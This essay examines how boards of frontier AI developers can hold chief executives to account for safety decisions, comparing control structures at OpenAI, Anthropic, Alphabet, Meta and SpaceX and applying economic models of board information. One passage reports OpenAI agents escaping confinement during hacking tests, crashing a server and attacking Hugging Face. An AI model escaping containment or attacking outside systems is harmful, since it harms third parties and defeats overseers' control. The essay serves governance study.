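# How boards hold chief executives to account for safety decisions at AI developers

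## What a board of directors is and what it can ask of a chief executive

A board of directors is the group of people who formally control a company or a nonprofit organisation. It appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, who runs the organisation from day to day. Most directors have jobs elsewhere, and they meet a few times a year. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have boards of this kind, as do banks and hospitals. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, are both incorporated in the US state of Delaware (jeanne-s, 2026), so Delaware corporate law determines much of what their directors may do.

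The chief executive of an AI developer decides, or lets others decide, when a model is safe enough to train further, use or sell. The board is normally the only body inside the organisation with the legal right to overrule the chief executive.

### How a board acts

Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a corporation's business is managed either by its board or under the board's direction. Large companies rely on the second option. Managers run the business, while directors approve the strategy and budget, monitor the results and decide who should be in charge. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, describes much the same division of labour in its 2023 principles of corporate governance, which list choosing, monitoring and, when necessary, replacing the chief executive among a board's key functions.

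A director acting alone cannot give the chief executive an order, because the board acts by majority vote at a meeting. Under Delaware's default rules, a quorum (the minimum attendance for a valid meeting) is a majority of the directors, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of nine, five directors can therefore hold a meeting and three of them can carry a vote. A company's charter and bylaws can change these numbers, and a charter can give some directors more votes than others. Directors can act without a meeting only if all of them consent in writing. A chief executive who sits on the board can therefore stop the other directors from dismissing them by written consent, but not by a vote at a meeting.

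Boards delegate much of their detailed work to committees, commonly on audit, executive pay and the nomination of new directors. A committee may consist of a single director, and it can exercise nearly all of the board's powers within terms the board sets, though it cannot, for instance, rewrite the bylaws. OpenAI also has a Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, this committee has the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. A committee can examine a subject in more depth than the full board can, but under the OECD principles the whole board remains responsible for the decisions.

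On paper, a board of directors can ask almost anything of a chief executive, and it can dismiss one without a trial. *The Delaware Way*, a plain-language guide published by the state of Delaware, lists hiring and firing executives among a board's business decisions. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess such decisions, even if they turn out badly, as long as most of the directors have no conflicting interest and the board acts with due care and in good faith. Short of dismissal, a board can demand a report, set the chief executive's targets and pay, keep certain decisions for itself, or reverse a decision it dislikes.

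How freely directors use these powers depends partly on how independent they are. An independent director does not work for the company and has no material tie to its management. The New York Stock Exchange's *Listed Company Manual* lets the board itself decide who qualifies, and listed companies need a majority of such directors, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Public Company Handbook*. OpenAI has no listed shares, but it promised the California Attorney General that a majority of the company's board would be independent, again as determined by the board. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, objects that two recent appointees, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The group wants OpenAI to say which directors it regards as independent and what standard it applies. Such commercial ties may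 or may not make a director more lenient, and friendship with the chief executive, which is harder to test for, could matter as much.

### Whose interests directors must serve

Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the organisation's interests ahead of their own. It includes a duty of loyalty, which forbids self-dealing and requires good faith, and a duty of care, which requires informed decisions. Delaware Corporate Law adds that directors should critically read what management gives them. The standard of care is lenient, however, because courts step in only at gross negligence and a company's charter can free directors from paying damages for carelessness. The Delaware Code also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. A director who believes a reassuring report about a new model, and has no reason to doubt it, probably runs little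 legal risk, although a related duty of oversight requires directors to set up a system for reporting serious risks.

The type of organisation determines whose interests directors have a duty to serve. In an ordinary corporation, directors must seek long-term value for shareholders and may weigh anyone else's interests only as a means to that end, according to the case law summarised in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026). A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its board serves the mission and the people the organisation exists to benefit. The EA Good Governance Project, which advises charities in the effective altruism movement, says that all power in a nonprofit belongs to the board until the board delegates it.

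A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company that names a public benefit in its charter. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated benefit. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations.

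Delaware first allowed public benefit corporations in 2013, but no court there ruled on their directors' duties until July 2026. The case concerned MPower Financing, a student-loan company short of cash, whose independent committee of directors accepted a financing deal that would raise two lenders' stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued. The court dismissed their claims and held that directors selling control of a public benefit corporation, unlike directors of an ordinary company, need not put the highest price for shareholders above all else. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, stress how strongly the ruling protects directors. If they were informed and disinterested, their decision stands unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it.

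The case did not concern AI safety, but its reasoning seems to apply there too. A board would have a strong legal defense if it held back a profitable model because it might endanger the public, or if it weighed that danger and released the model anyway. Members of the public cannot sue over how directors balance such interests. Only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares can, or in a listed company those with $2 million worth if that is less.

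OpenAI's directors work under a tighter rule on safety and security issues. According to the California Attorney General, the company's charter requires the board to consider only the mission when it deals with these issues, not shareholders' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The rule's effect depends heavily on which issues count as safety and security issues, and Not For Private Gain pointed out in September 2026 that OpenAI had never publicly described how it interprets the phrase.

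### What counts as a safety decision

A workable definition is any choice that materially raises or lowers the chance of serious harm from a developer's models. At a frontier developer that takes in at least the following:

- whether to start or continue training a model, and under what confinement
- whether staff or automated systems may use a model inside the company before release, with what access and under whose supervision
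- whether to release it, to whom and with which safeguards
- whether to pause training, testing or deployment after a warning, and when to resume
- how much money, staff and computing power to give to safeguards.

Formal rules tend to focus on releases, which are the decisions outsiders see. The attorneys general of California and Delaware both put on record that OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it (Delaware News 2025). The committee's remit also covers model development, which matters because AI systems can do harm when no release is involved, as they did in summer 2026. During internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their confinement and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain's account, drawn largely from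 OpenAI's disclosures, on June 27 responders linked suspicious activity to the tests and advised that there was no need to stop them. On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing on July 7, and the attack came soon afterwards. It is not public whether the safety committee heard about any of this before the attack.

Employees made those choices, and no board could have made them all because there are too many and they come too fast. A board can decide in advance which decisions must come to it. It can hold the chief executive accountable for how the company makes the rest, including choices made by engineers the chief executive has never met.

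### What accountability requires

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about European Union institutions, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In a company, the chief executive is the actor and the board is the forum.

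Scholars disagree about whether the definition should include consequences. Some think reporting and debate are enough, but in Bovens's view the possibility of a sanction, even if never used, separates accountability from voluntarily supplying information. He counts both vetoes and rewards as consequences. Transparency alone does not qualify as accountability, because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. A developer can publish a long safety report without its chief executive having to answer to anyone for its contents, and a presentation to directors who say nothing adds little accountability.

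A board holding the chief executive to account for the decision to resume testing on July 7 would ask who approved the restart and on what evidence. It would judge whether that evidence was good enough, given what people knew on the day. It would then respond by accepting the explanation, ordering a halt, cutting a bonus or, at the extreme, looking for a successor. All of this comes after the decision, which is a weakness where the harm cannot be undone. But Bovens adds that accountability also works through anticipation, and a chief executive who expects those questions has a reason to settle the answers before restarting. The expectation has to be credible, however. Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, includes building a capacity to sanction in his description of accountability, and a board that has never considered who would replace the chief executive may lack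 that capacity.

### Why boards are weak

In *Nonprofit Boards are Weird*, Holden Karnofsky gives a blunt account of why boards so often fail at this. He sat on five boards when he wrote it, including that of Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker. He argues from experience, naming no organisations and offering no data.

Karnofsky argues that a task goes well when one person has the power to make decisions, the time to engage with them, clear responsibility for the result, and something to lose if it goes badly. A chief executive has all four, but a nonprofit board has little besides the power. Its members may give the role only a few hours a year, and often know almost nothing about the organisation they control. Nobody is sure which director is responsible for what, so at crucial moments each can wait for another to speak up. Only the other directors can remove a director, so they have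 what he calls "~zero accountability". Such boards tend either to approve whatever the chief executive proposes or to fuss over whatever the chief executive happens to mention. On the rare occasions when a board needs to step in, it is unclear how it would find out.

In Karnofsky's view, directors cannot run the organisation, so they should concentrate on a few duties and otherwise stay out of the way. The first duty is to judge the chief executive. Karnofsky thinks the best test of a director is whether that person would get the chief executive replaced when, and only when, this served the mission. He borrows a traffic-light scheme from the investor Reid Hoffman. At green, the chief executive decides and the board advises. At yellow, the board has doubts about the chief executive. Hoffman insists that this stage be short, with agreed conditions for leaving it, because a chief executive under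 indefinite suspicion cannot lead. At red, the board knows that it needs someone new.

Even at green, Karnofsky reserves some matters for the board, including big irreversible risks. He suggests setting aside about an hour of full-board time a year for these matters, and more if a third of the directors think something is serious. This is far too little for a frontier developer, which routinely makes decisions with irreversible consequences, though it may suit a small charity.

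Karnofsky guesses that roughly half of his points apply to companies. He thinks company and nonprofit boards both suffer from low engagement and unclear individual responsibility. Companies do better because their directors at least share a clear financial goal, and shareholders can replace directors who fail at it. These advantages probably apply less to AI developers than to most companies. Directors of a public benefit corporation have to balance several interests, which makes their goal less clear, somewhat like a nonprofit's mission. A chief executive can also increase revenue while neglecting safeguards, and the accounts will not show the neglect, just as the head of a nonprofit can raise plenty of money while serving its mission badly. At OpenAI, the nonprofit's board alone appoints the company's directors, so discontented investors cannot elect new ones.

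OpenAI's directors do face a real check, though it comes from an official outside the company. The California Attorney General supervises charitable assets by law, and the 2025 agreement adds regular meetings and 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the company's control or mission. However, members of the nonprofit's board need only make themselves available twice a year.

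The board remains the main check on the chief executive, but it needs more than the power to dismiss. Enough directors must be willing and able to vote against the chief executive. They must also learn of the decision in question, preferably from someone other than the person who made it, and understand it well enough to tell a sound explanation from a merely plausible one. If they never hear of a warning like that of June 27, they cannot judge it, however many votes they have. Finally, they must act, and their action must survive the reaction of staff and investors.

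## Who can remove the chief executive at each leading AI developer

In most companies, shareholders decide who sits on the board. One person with more than half of the shareholders' votes can therefore replace directors who dismiss a chief executive that person wants to keep, and the new directors can reinstate the executive. *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* (Wang and Binnie, 2026) cites the Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk, who said that dismissal is usually left to the board and that controlling shareholders "rely on their power to replace the board".

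A board can hold the head of the whole company to account, but that person may not run its AI laboratory. At OpenAI and Anthropic, which do little besides AI, the same person leads both. Google DeepMind is a laboratory inside Alphabet, Google's parent company. Its head, Demis Hassabis, has the title of chief executive but works for Sundar Pichai, who runs Alphabet. If Alphabet's directors lost confidence in Hassabis, they would normally press Pichai to replace him, a much smaller step than dismissing Pichai. xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, became part of his rocket company, SpaceX, on February 2, 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document that companies file before selling shares to the public. SpaceX's chief executive now answers for xAI's models, and its directors oversee rockets and satellites as well.

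The table compares the five companies. The percentages for Alphabet and Meta are rounded from their 2025 proxy statements, which companies send to shareholders before an annual meeting.

| Company | Who elects the directors | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Votes held by founders or chief executive | Who can remove the directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Shareholders | The board | Larry Page and Sergey Brin: together a little over half. Pichai: very few | Page and Brin, if they agree |
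| Meta | Shareholders | The board | Mark Zuckerberg: about 61% | Zuckerberg |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Holders of Class B shares elect a majority, all shareholders the rest | Holders of most Class B votes | Musk: enough to control both elections | Musk |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The company's board | None that count in electing directors | The OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven, shareholders the other three | The board | Seven co-founders: together 50.1%, except on the trust's four seats | The trust for its four, the co-founders for the other three |

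### Alphabet and Meta

Founders of technology companies often hold shares with extra votes, which let them keep control after selling most of the company. At Alphabet and Meta, a Class A share carries one vote and a Class B share carries ten. Alphabet also has Class C shares with no vote. Outside investors mostly hold Class A or Class C, while founders and other early insiders hold Class B.

If a company has only one-vote and ten-vote shares, and ten-vote shares make up a fraction *b* of the total, they carry 10*b* / (1 + 9*b*) of the votes. That is a majority once *b* passes one eleventh, or about 9%. At 13.5% of the shares, they carry 61% of the votes, which is roughly Zuckerberg's position at Meta. His lead over the other insiders was smaller at first. Facebook, as Meta was then called, also gave extra-vote shares to other early holders, and Wang and Binnie note that voting power became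 more concentrated as early investors sold.

If every other Meta director voted to dismiss Zuckerberg, he would lose the job, but he could regain it within weeks or months. He would still own his shares, which give him 61% of the vote, enough to replace the directors even if every other shareholder backed them. Meta's directors stand for election every year, so he could replace them at the next annual meeting at the latest, and a majority shareholder can often act sooner. His removal would last longer only if he chose not to use his votes, perhaps because the directors' public reasons for dismissing him had made his return too damaging.

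Directors who know this may see little point in trying to remove him. They can still resign in protest or record their objections, and a temporary dismissal might be useful if it delayed a dangerous release, but none of these gives them a stable way to replace him.

Alphabet's board is in a better position, because Pichai is a hired manager who does not control its election. Google's founders, Page and Brin, sit on the board and each hold roughly a quarter of the votes. If both wanted Pichai to stay, they could replace directors who had dismissed him. If they disagreed, their votes would nearly cancel out and the remaining shareholders, who hold a little under half, would decide. A united board could therefore dismiss Pichai, and could probably do so against one founder's wishes if most other investors supported it. Whether Alphabet dismisses a chief executive over safety depends in the end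 on Page and Brin. They do not run the company day to day, so they can judge Pichai with more distance than Zuckerberg can judge himself, but no rule obliges them to give safety any particular weight.

### SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX, which listed its shares in June 2026, uses the same ten-to-one voting ratio and adds two further protections for Musk. Holders of Class B shares elect a majority of the directors by themselves and vote with the other shareholders on the remaining seats. In its June filing, SpaceX left blank the percentage of votes Musk would hold. But it told investors that he would control the election of a board majority as long as he held most of the Class B votes, and the election of the other directors as long as he held most of the combined votes.

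The second protection is a clause, reproduced in *Reading SpaceX's S-1* (2026), that allows Musk to be removed as director, chairman or chief executive only if holders of a majority of the Class B votes approve in a separate vote. Since Musk holds most of those votes, he would have to agree to his own dismissal. Bebchuk told Wang and Binnie that the provision is uncommon. They explain that the board typically keeps the formal authority to remove the chief executive, even at companies with shares that carry extra votes.

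Meta's directors could dismiss Zuckerberg and oblige him to reverse the dismissal in public. On the clause's plain meaning, SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Musk, though governance experts cautioned Wang and Binnie that the full effect depends on the details of the company's founding documents. The directors keep other powers, such as demanding reports or refusing to approve a budget, but Musk chairs the nine-member board and can replace most of its members if he dislikes how they use those powers.

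Shareholders have little recourse either. CNA's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO* describes filing excerpts with provisions that could force legal disputes into arbitration and restrict where shareholders can bring them. SpaceX is a Texas company, so the Delaware rules that govern OpenAI and Anthropic do not apply to it. Musk is the only one of the five chief executives whose board cannot lawfully dismiss him without his consent.

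### OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The nonprofit's board remained in charge of both, and in November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have left the nonprofit with almost no control over the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated changes, and the version that took effect in October 2025 preserved the nonprofit's formal control. The subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, with no caps on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%.

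The OpenAI Foundation controls the company through a right to appoint and remove all of its directors. This right is separate from the Foundation's 26% stake, which would lose an ordinary shareholder vote. Altman received no shares in the restructuring, and even a large shareholding would not have helped him elect a friendlier board.

A majority of the company's directors can vote to dismiss the chief executive. If they refuse, the Foundation's board can remove them and appoint others who will. The Foundation's directors choose their own successors, so its board has final authority within the organisation.

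OpenAI has two boards that could each bring about Altman's removal, but they had nearly the same members when the restructuring took effect. Every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board, and Altman sat on both. The Foundation's board therefore adds few people who could look at the same events afresh, and directors who approve of Altman's conduct in one meeting are unlikely to condemn it in the other. The Foundation's board might still help if the company's directors felt torn between investors and the mission, because as Foundation directors they answer only for the mission.

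Delaware's attorney general secured a commitment that, within a year of the restructuring, at least two Foundation directors, including the safety committee's chair, would not sit on the company's board. This would slightly reduce the overlap between the two boards. Two such directors could raise concerns that the others had missed or played down, but on a board of about eight they could not remove anyone without persuading several colleagues who also serve the company.

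The company has since enlarged its own board. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO* reports the July 2026 appointment of David Vélez and Robin Vince, who was to chair the audit committee. Critics have questioned both chief executives' commercial ties to OpenAI. New directors on the company's board can bring fresh views to a vote on Altman, but the Foundation's independence depends on who sits on the Foundation's board.

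A stock-market listing could change these rights. OpenAI announced on June 8, 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* explains that a confidential submission lets the regulator review a company's disclosures before the public sees them. OpenAI said a listing "may be a while" off. Until it publishes the filing, outsiders cannot tell whether it plans new share classes or any change to the Foundation's right to appoint directors. OpenAI would at least have to notify the California Attorney General of a change to the Foundation's control.

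### Anthropic

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from Anthropic's management and investors, has the power to choose most of the company's directors. Anthropic set it up in 2023 with five trustee seats. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trustees bring expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and the trust's arrangements keep them from having any financial interest in the company. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

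The trust acts through a single Class T share, which carries no right to profits. Its power to elect and remove directors grew in stages as Anthropic reached preset dates and funding milestones, and it now covers four of the seven seats. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, directly. To remove him, the trustees would need to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them with directors who agreed.

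In early October 2026 the trust had filled only three of its four seats on Anthropic's board, with Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a reading of the company's charter posted on the forum LessWrong. Holders of common shares had elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and holders of preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi.

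With one of its four seats empty, the trust may be unable to dismiss Amodei without another director's help. A board with seven seats normally needs four directors present to hold a meeting. If the trust filled all four of its seats, its directors could meet and dismiss him even if the other three stayed away or voted against. With only three, they would need another director to attend. If all six attended and the other three supported Amodei, the vote would be tied, and loops reports that the charter at the time gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie. It would be strange if that rule covered a vote on his own job, but nobody has tested it. Loops also expected Anthropic to amend the charter again just before listing, so the rule may no longer apply.

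#### The co-founders' votes

Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 and began trading on Nasdaq on November 19. The listing left the trust with four of the seven board seats, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), but changed who controls the other three.

Founder LLC, which the seven co-founders own, now holds one Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Public investors, who hold Class A shares, have the remaining 49.9%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The trust's and the founders' rights do not depend on how much of the company they own, and issuing more shares does not dilute those rights, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting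 rights*, which relays reporting by CNBC.

Each continuing founder has one vote, and the founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share, so Dario Amodei needs three of the other six to agree with him. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* contrasts this with SpaceX, where power is concentrated in Musk. The difference is real but easy to overstate, because one of the six is Amodei's sister and the whole group has worked together since leaving OpenAI in 2020.

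If the trust's four directors dismissed Amodei, the founders could keep him on the board but could not use their 50.1% to replace the directors who had dismissed him. At Meta, Zuckerberg could use his votes to replace directors who dismissed him. On a simple count of votes, Anthropic's chief executive is therefore easier to remove than Meta's or SpaceX's, provided the trust appoints directors willing to dismiss him.

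There is some reason to doubt that these directors would act on safety grounds alone. Hastings co-founded Netflix, Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell is a former White House official. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who follows AI developers closely, writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a body for good governance and not one for AI safety. This judges people by their careers, and directors who have run large organisations may be quicker to recognise an evasive chief executive. But a board made up this way would depend heavily on others to explain the technical risks.

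The trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so its nominating and governance committee doesn't have to be fully independent. Anthropic has used this exemption to put a member of management, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

Once most of the founders have left and the Class F share has lapsed, Anthropic's board is to divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. Only about a third of the seats would then come up for ordinary election each year. Mowshowitz thinks the founders will largely run Anthropic for now, but he expects the trust to run it after that change.

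#### How the trust's powers can change

In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the trust's designers described three ways to amend its powers. The trustees and shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a board majority, so that route has closed. The third route, which the designers called a kind of failsafe, lets a large enough majority of shareholders amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. It protects the company if trustees behave badly, but shareholders could also use it to shield a chief executive from trustees who are doing their job.

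The exact terms for overriding the trust are hard to find. Loops found no provision in the charter that let other shareholders override it. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's agreement. Loops inferred that any override must be in the trust agreement, which was not public in early October. After reading the registration statement later that month, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders could overrule the trust if the employees joined them. Employees other than the founders are to hold Class E shares, which carry votes on a limited set of matters.

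The founders probably do not have enough votes to do it alone. Besides the Class F share, they together own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some options. That is roughly an eighth of all shares, based on the listing price of $83, which valued the company at about $1.1 trillion. Adding those votes to the 50.1% brings their total to the high fifties, below the two-thirds that companies often require for a supermajority.

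The employees could therefore decide whether a dismissal lasted. If the trust's directors removed Amodei over a safety decision and most of the staff agreed, the founders would have no obvious way to restore him. If the staff sided with him, as most OpenAI employees did with Altman in 2023, they and the founders might together be able to take away the power the trust had just used.

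## What formal power is worth to a board that lacks information

The directors of OpenAI, Anthropic or Alphabet can lawfully overrule or dismiss the chief executive, but they will do so over a safety decision only if they know enough about the decision to object. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over decisions. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) shows mathematically how someone can have formal authority without real authority. Its first example is a board and its management.

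### How an informed chief executive gains control

In Aghion and Tirole's theory, a principal (here the board) has the right to decide, and an agent (here the chief executive) proposes what to do. The company can carry out one of several projects, or none. The projects look alike until someone investigates. Each would bring the board a gain or a loss, and the chief executive a private benefit, such as better career prospects, or a private loss. Doing nothing brings neither side a gain or a loss. Some projects are bad enough that neither side would pick a project at random.

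The board learns what every project would bring with probability *E*, and the chief executive does so with probability *e*. More thorough investigation costs more: *g*ₚ(*E*) for the board and *g*ₐ(*e*) for the chief executive. The board's favourite project would bring it *B*, and the chief executive's favourite would bring the chief executive *b*. Two numbers above 0 and no greater than 1 measure how well their interests match. If the chief executive's favourite goes ahead, the board can expect *αB*. If the board's favourite goes ahead, the chief executive can expect *βb*. The expected payoffs are:

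- for the board, *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*ₚ(*E*)
- for the chief executive, *Eβb* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *g*ₐ(*e*)

The first term in each line covers cases where the board is informed and picks its own favourite project, whatever the chief executive recommends. The second covers cases where only the chief executive is informed. The chief executive then proposes the project they like best, and the board accepts it because *αB* is more than the zero it would get by refusing. Directors may know that the chief executive's interests differ from theirs, but they approve anyway because they cannot tell which project they would prefer.

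Suppose *B* is 100, *α* is 0.6, and the chief executive is informed 90% of the time and the board 10%. The board chooses for itself in 10% of cases and approves the chief executive's choice in 81%. In the other 9%, nobody knows enough to act. The board's expected payoff is 58.6, before subtracting the effort of investigating. If the board were informed half the time, its expected payoff would be 77. With perfectly matched interests (*α* = 1), the same improvement would raise the payoff only from 91 to 95. Directors who trust the chief executive therefore have less reason to investigate, which saves effort if the trust is deserved but makes them more likely to approve bad choices if it is not.

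Aghion and Tirole identify several conditions that shift real authority towards the agent, and boards meet most of them. Directors have too much to oversee in too little time. When several people share the benefit of an investigation, each may leave the work to the others, much as Karnofsky observed of nonprofit boards. A principal who loses money by waiting will also make only a cursory check. Aghion and Tirole suggest, without proving it, that an agent may therefore delay proposing a project that the principal would dislike. Directors who first hear of a release a few days before launch might treat the timing as a reason to look more closely.

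In Aghion and Tirole's theory, more oversight discourages initiative, because an agent who expects the principal to overrule them puts less effort into finding good projects. They contrast this with situations where both sides know in advance what counts as misconduct, such as embezzlement or cheating on taxes, and closer checking simply improves behaviour. Much of a developer's safety work seems to belong with these cases. A board can check whether staff ran a required test, or whether the right person approved a restart, without discouraging initiative. It has more reason for restraint where nobody yet knows the right safeguard and engineers need room to look for it.

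### When an uninformed board should refuse

In this theory, an uninformed board approves the chief executive's favourite project because that project never harms the board. Releasing an AI model can do harm, and an example with invented numbers shows how much difference this makes.

Suppose the directors believe that an AI model is safe with probability 0.95. Releasing it has a payoff of 1 if it is safe and −*L* if it is not, while refusing has a payoff of 0. The expected payoff of release is 0.95 − 0.05*L*, which is negative when *L* exceeds 19, so a board with no further information should then refuse.

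Directors can apply this rule without understanding machine learning, as long as they have a rough idea of the odds and of how bad the harm could be. A faulty product that leads to refunds and repairs may cost far less than 19 times the value of a successful launch. If the AI model could help someone kill thousands of people, the harm would be far greater, and refusal should be the starting point.

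The odds deserve as much attention as the harm. If the directors thought the AI model had a 90% chance of being safe, their limit on harm would be 9, and at 99% it would be 99. A chief executive who persuades them to raise their estimate from 90% to 99% increases the harm they will risk elevenfold, possibly without showing them any test results.

The board could also use an independent test that catches 80% of unsafe AI models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones. Out of 10,000 AI models like this one, 9,500 would be safe and 500 unsafe. The test would pass 8,550 of the safe ones and 100 of the unsafe ones. If the model passes, the board should therefore approve it as long as *L* is below 8,550 / 100, or 85.5. The test lets the board approve many releases that it would otherwise have to refuse, and the directors need to know only the test's error rates and that nobody tampered with the result.

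### Who controls what the board hears

Management can undo much of this benefit without lying. Suppose it may rerun a failed test once and report only the pass, and the two results are independent. Of the AI models that failed the first run, 855 of the 950 safe ones and 80 of the 400 unsafe ones would pass the second. The board would then see passes for 9,405 safe and 180 unsafe models, and the limit would fall to about 52.

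| What happened in the example | Approve only if *L* is below |
|---|---|
| No test | 19 |
| One run, which the AI model passed | 85.5 |
| A pass in one of up to two runs | 52 |
| A pass in one of up to three runs | 39 |
| A pass in one of up to ten runs | 21 |
| A failure followed by a pass, with both reported | 10.7 |

With enough hidden reruns, almost every AI model passes, so the board is back at 19, where it started. The last row shows that directors who know a model failed once and then passed should be more cautious than if nobody had tested it. If the report gives only the result "passed", they can't tell that model from one that passed at the first attempt.

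Hidden reruns can even leave a board worse off than having no test. If *L* is 60, a board without a test refuses and gets 0. With an honest single test, it approves after a pass and gains about 0.26 on average. If management secretly reruns failures, it still approves after every reported pass but loses about 0.14 on average.

In this example, one hidden rerun lowers the limit as much as replacing the test with one that catches only 67% of unsafe AI models. Unless someone told the directors how many times the test had been run, a director who understood it fully would make the same mistake as one who didn't understand it at all. Control over what information reaches the board can therefore matter as much as the directors' technical understanding.

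The example overstates the damage if the runs are not independent. A fault that shows up every time will make the second run fail too. Reruns also have legitimate uses, because the first failure may have been a fluke or engineers may have since fixed the problem. The board can allow for all this if it sees every result and knows what changed between runs.

*Optimal Pre-Analysis Plans* (2022) studies a similar problem in research, where an analyst can leave out results but cannot lie about them. Before seeing the data, the analyst can send the decision-maker a message, such as an analysis plan. A board could similarly ask management to list, before testing starts, the tests, the number of runs and the results that would count as a failure. Directors could then notice a missing result without knowing how to interpret the others.

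In theory, a sceptical board might not need such a plan, but only if it knows that a result exists. If directors then assume that any result management withholds is the worst possible, management gains by disclosing anything better. When management may never have run the test, its silence could mean either ignorance or bad news. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that a decision-maker can get all the relevant information even from a single interested party, if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and the party's preferences. Few boards meet these conditions when assessing a new AI model.

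People are also less suspicious than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports laboratory experiments in which participants with private information disclosed favourable news and withheld unfavourable news. Many recipients were not sceptical enough about what they had not been told, at least without repeated feedback. Directors vote on only a few major releases a year and may never learn what management left out, so they probably get little of the feedback that would make them warier.

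### Why a chief executive may tell a strict board less

Adams and Ferreira (2005) argue in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* that hiring tougher directors can backfire. In their model, a board both advises and monitors the chief executive. The chief executive welcomes good advice, which requires informed directors. But informed directors are also more likely to overrule the chief executive, who values control.

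In their theory, the chief executive compares a gain with a loss. Let *v* be the uncertainty about the best project without useful advice, and *r* the uncertainty that remains after advice from an informed board. Let *k* be the value the chief executive places on keeping control, and *p* the extra chance that the board takes over the decision once it is informed. The chief executive tells the board what they know if

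*v* − *r* ≥ *p*(*k* − *r*)

The left side is the benefit of better advice. The right side is the expected loss of control, reduced by *r* because an informed board makes a better decision when it takes over. Adams and Ferreira measure the board's independence by a number *I* between 0 and 1, and *p* equals *I* times *r*, so a more independent board is more likely to use what it learns to intervene. If *k* is large enough, the chief executive stays silent once the board's independence exceeds a certain level.

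Shareholders may then do better with a friendlier board that hears more, but only if the chief executive cares moderately about control. A chief executive who cares little about it will inform even a fully independent board. One who cares a great deal would share information only with a board too friendly to be of much use, so shareholders may do better with strict directors who find out what they can for themselves. Aghion and Tirole reach a related result in a theory that does not involve board advice. In it, a subordinate helps the superior investigate only if *β* is greater than *e*, which requires their interests to be fairly close.

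Adams and Ferreira's argument depends on the board needing the chief executive for information. Their model includes a probability that only the chief executive has the relevant facts. As that probability falls, fewer companies benefit from a friendly board. Testers or safety staff who report directly to directors would lower that probability. Adams and Ferreira also warn that independence will not improve oversight unless boards get better access to information. A developer that wants stricter directors should therefore set up these reporting lines first, or at least at the same time.

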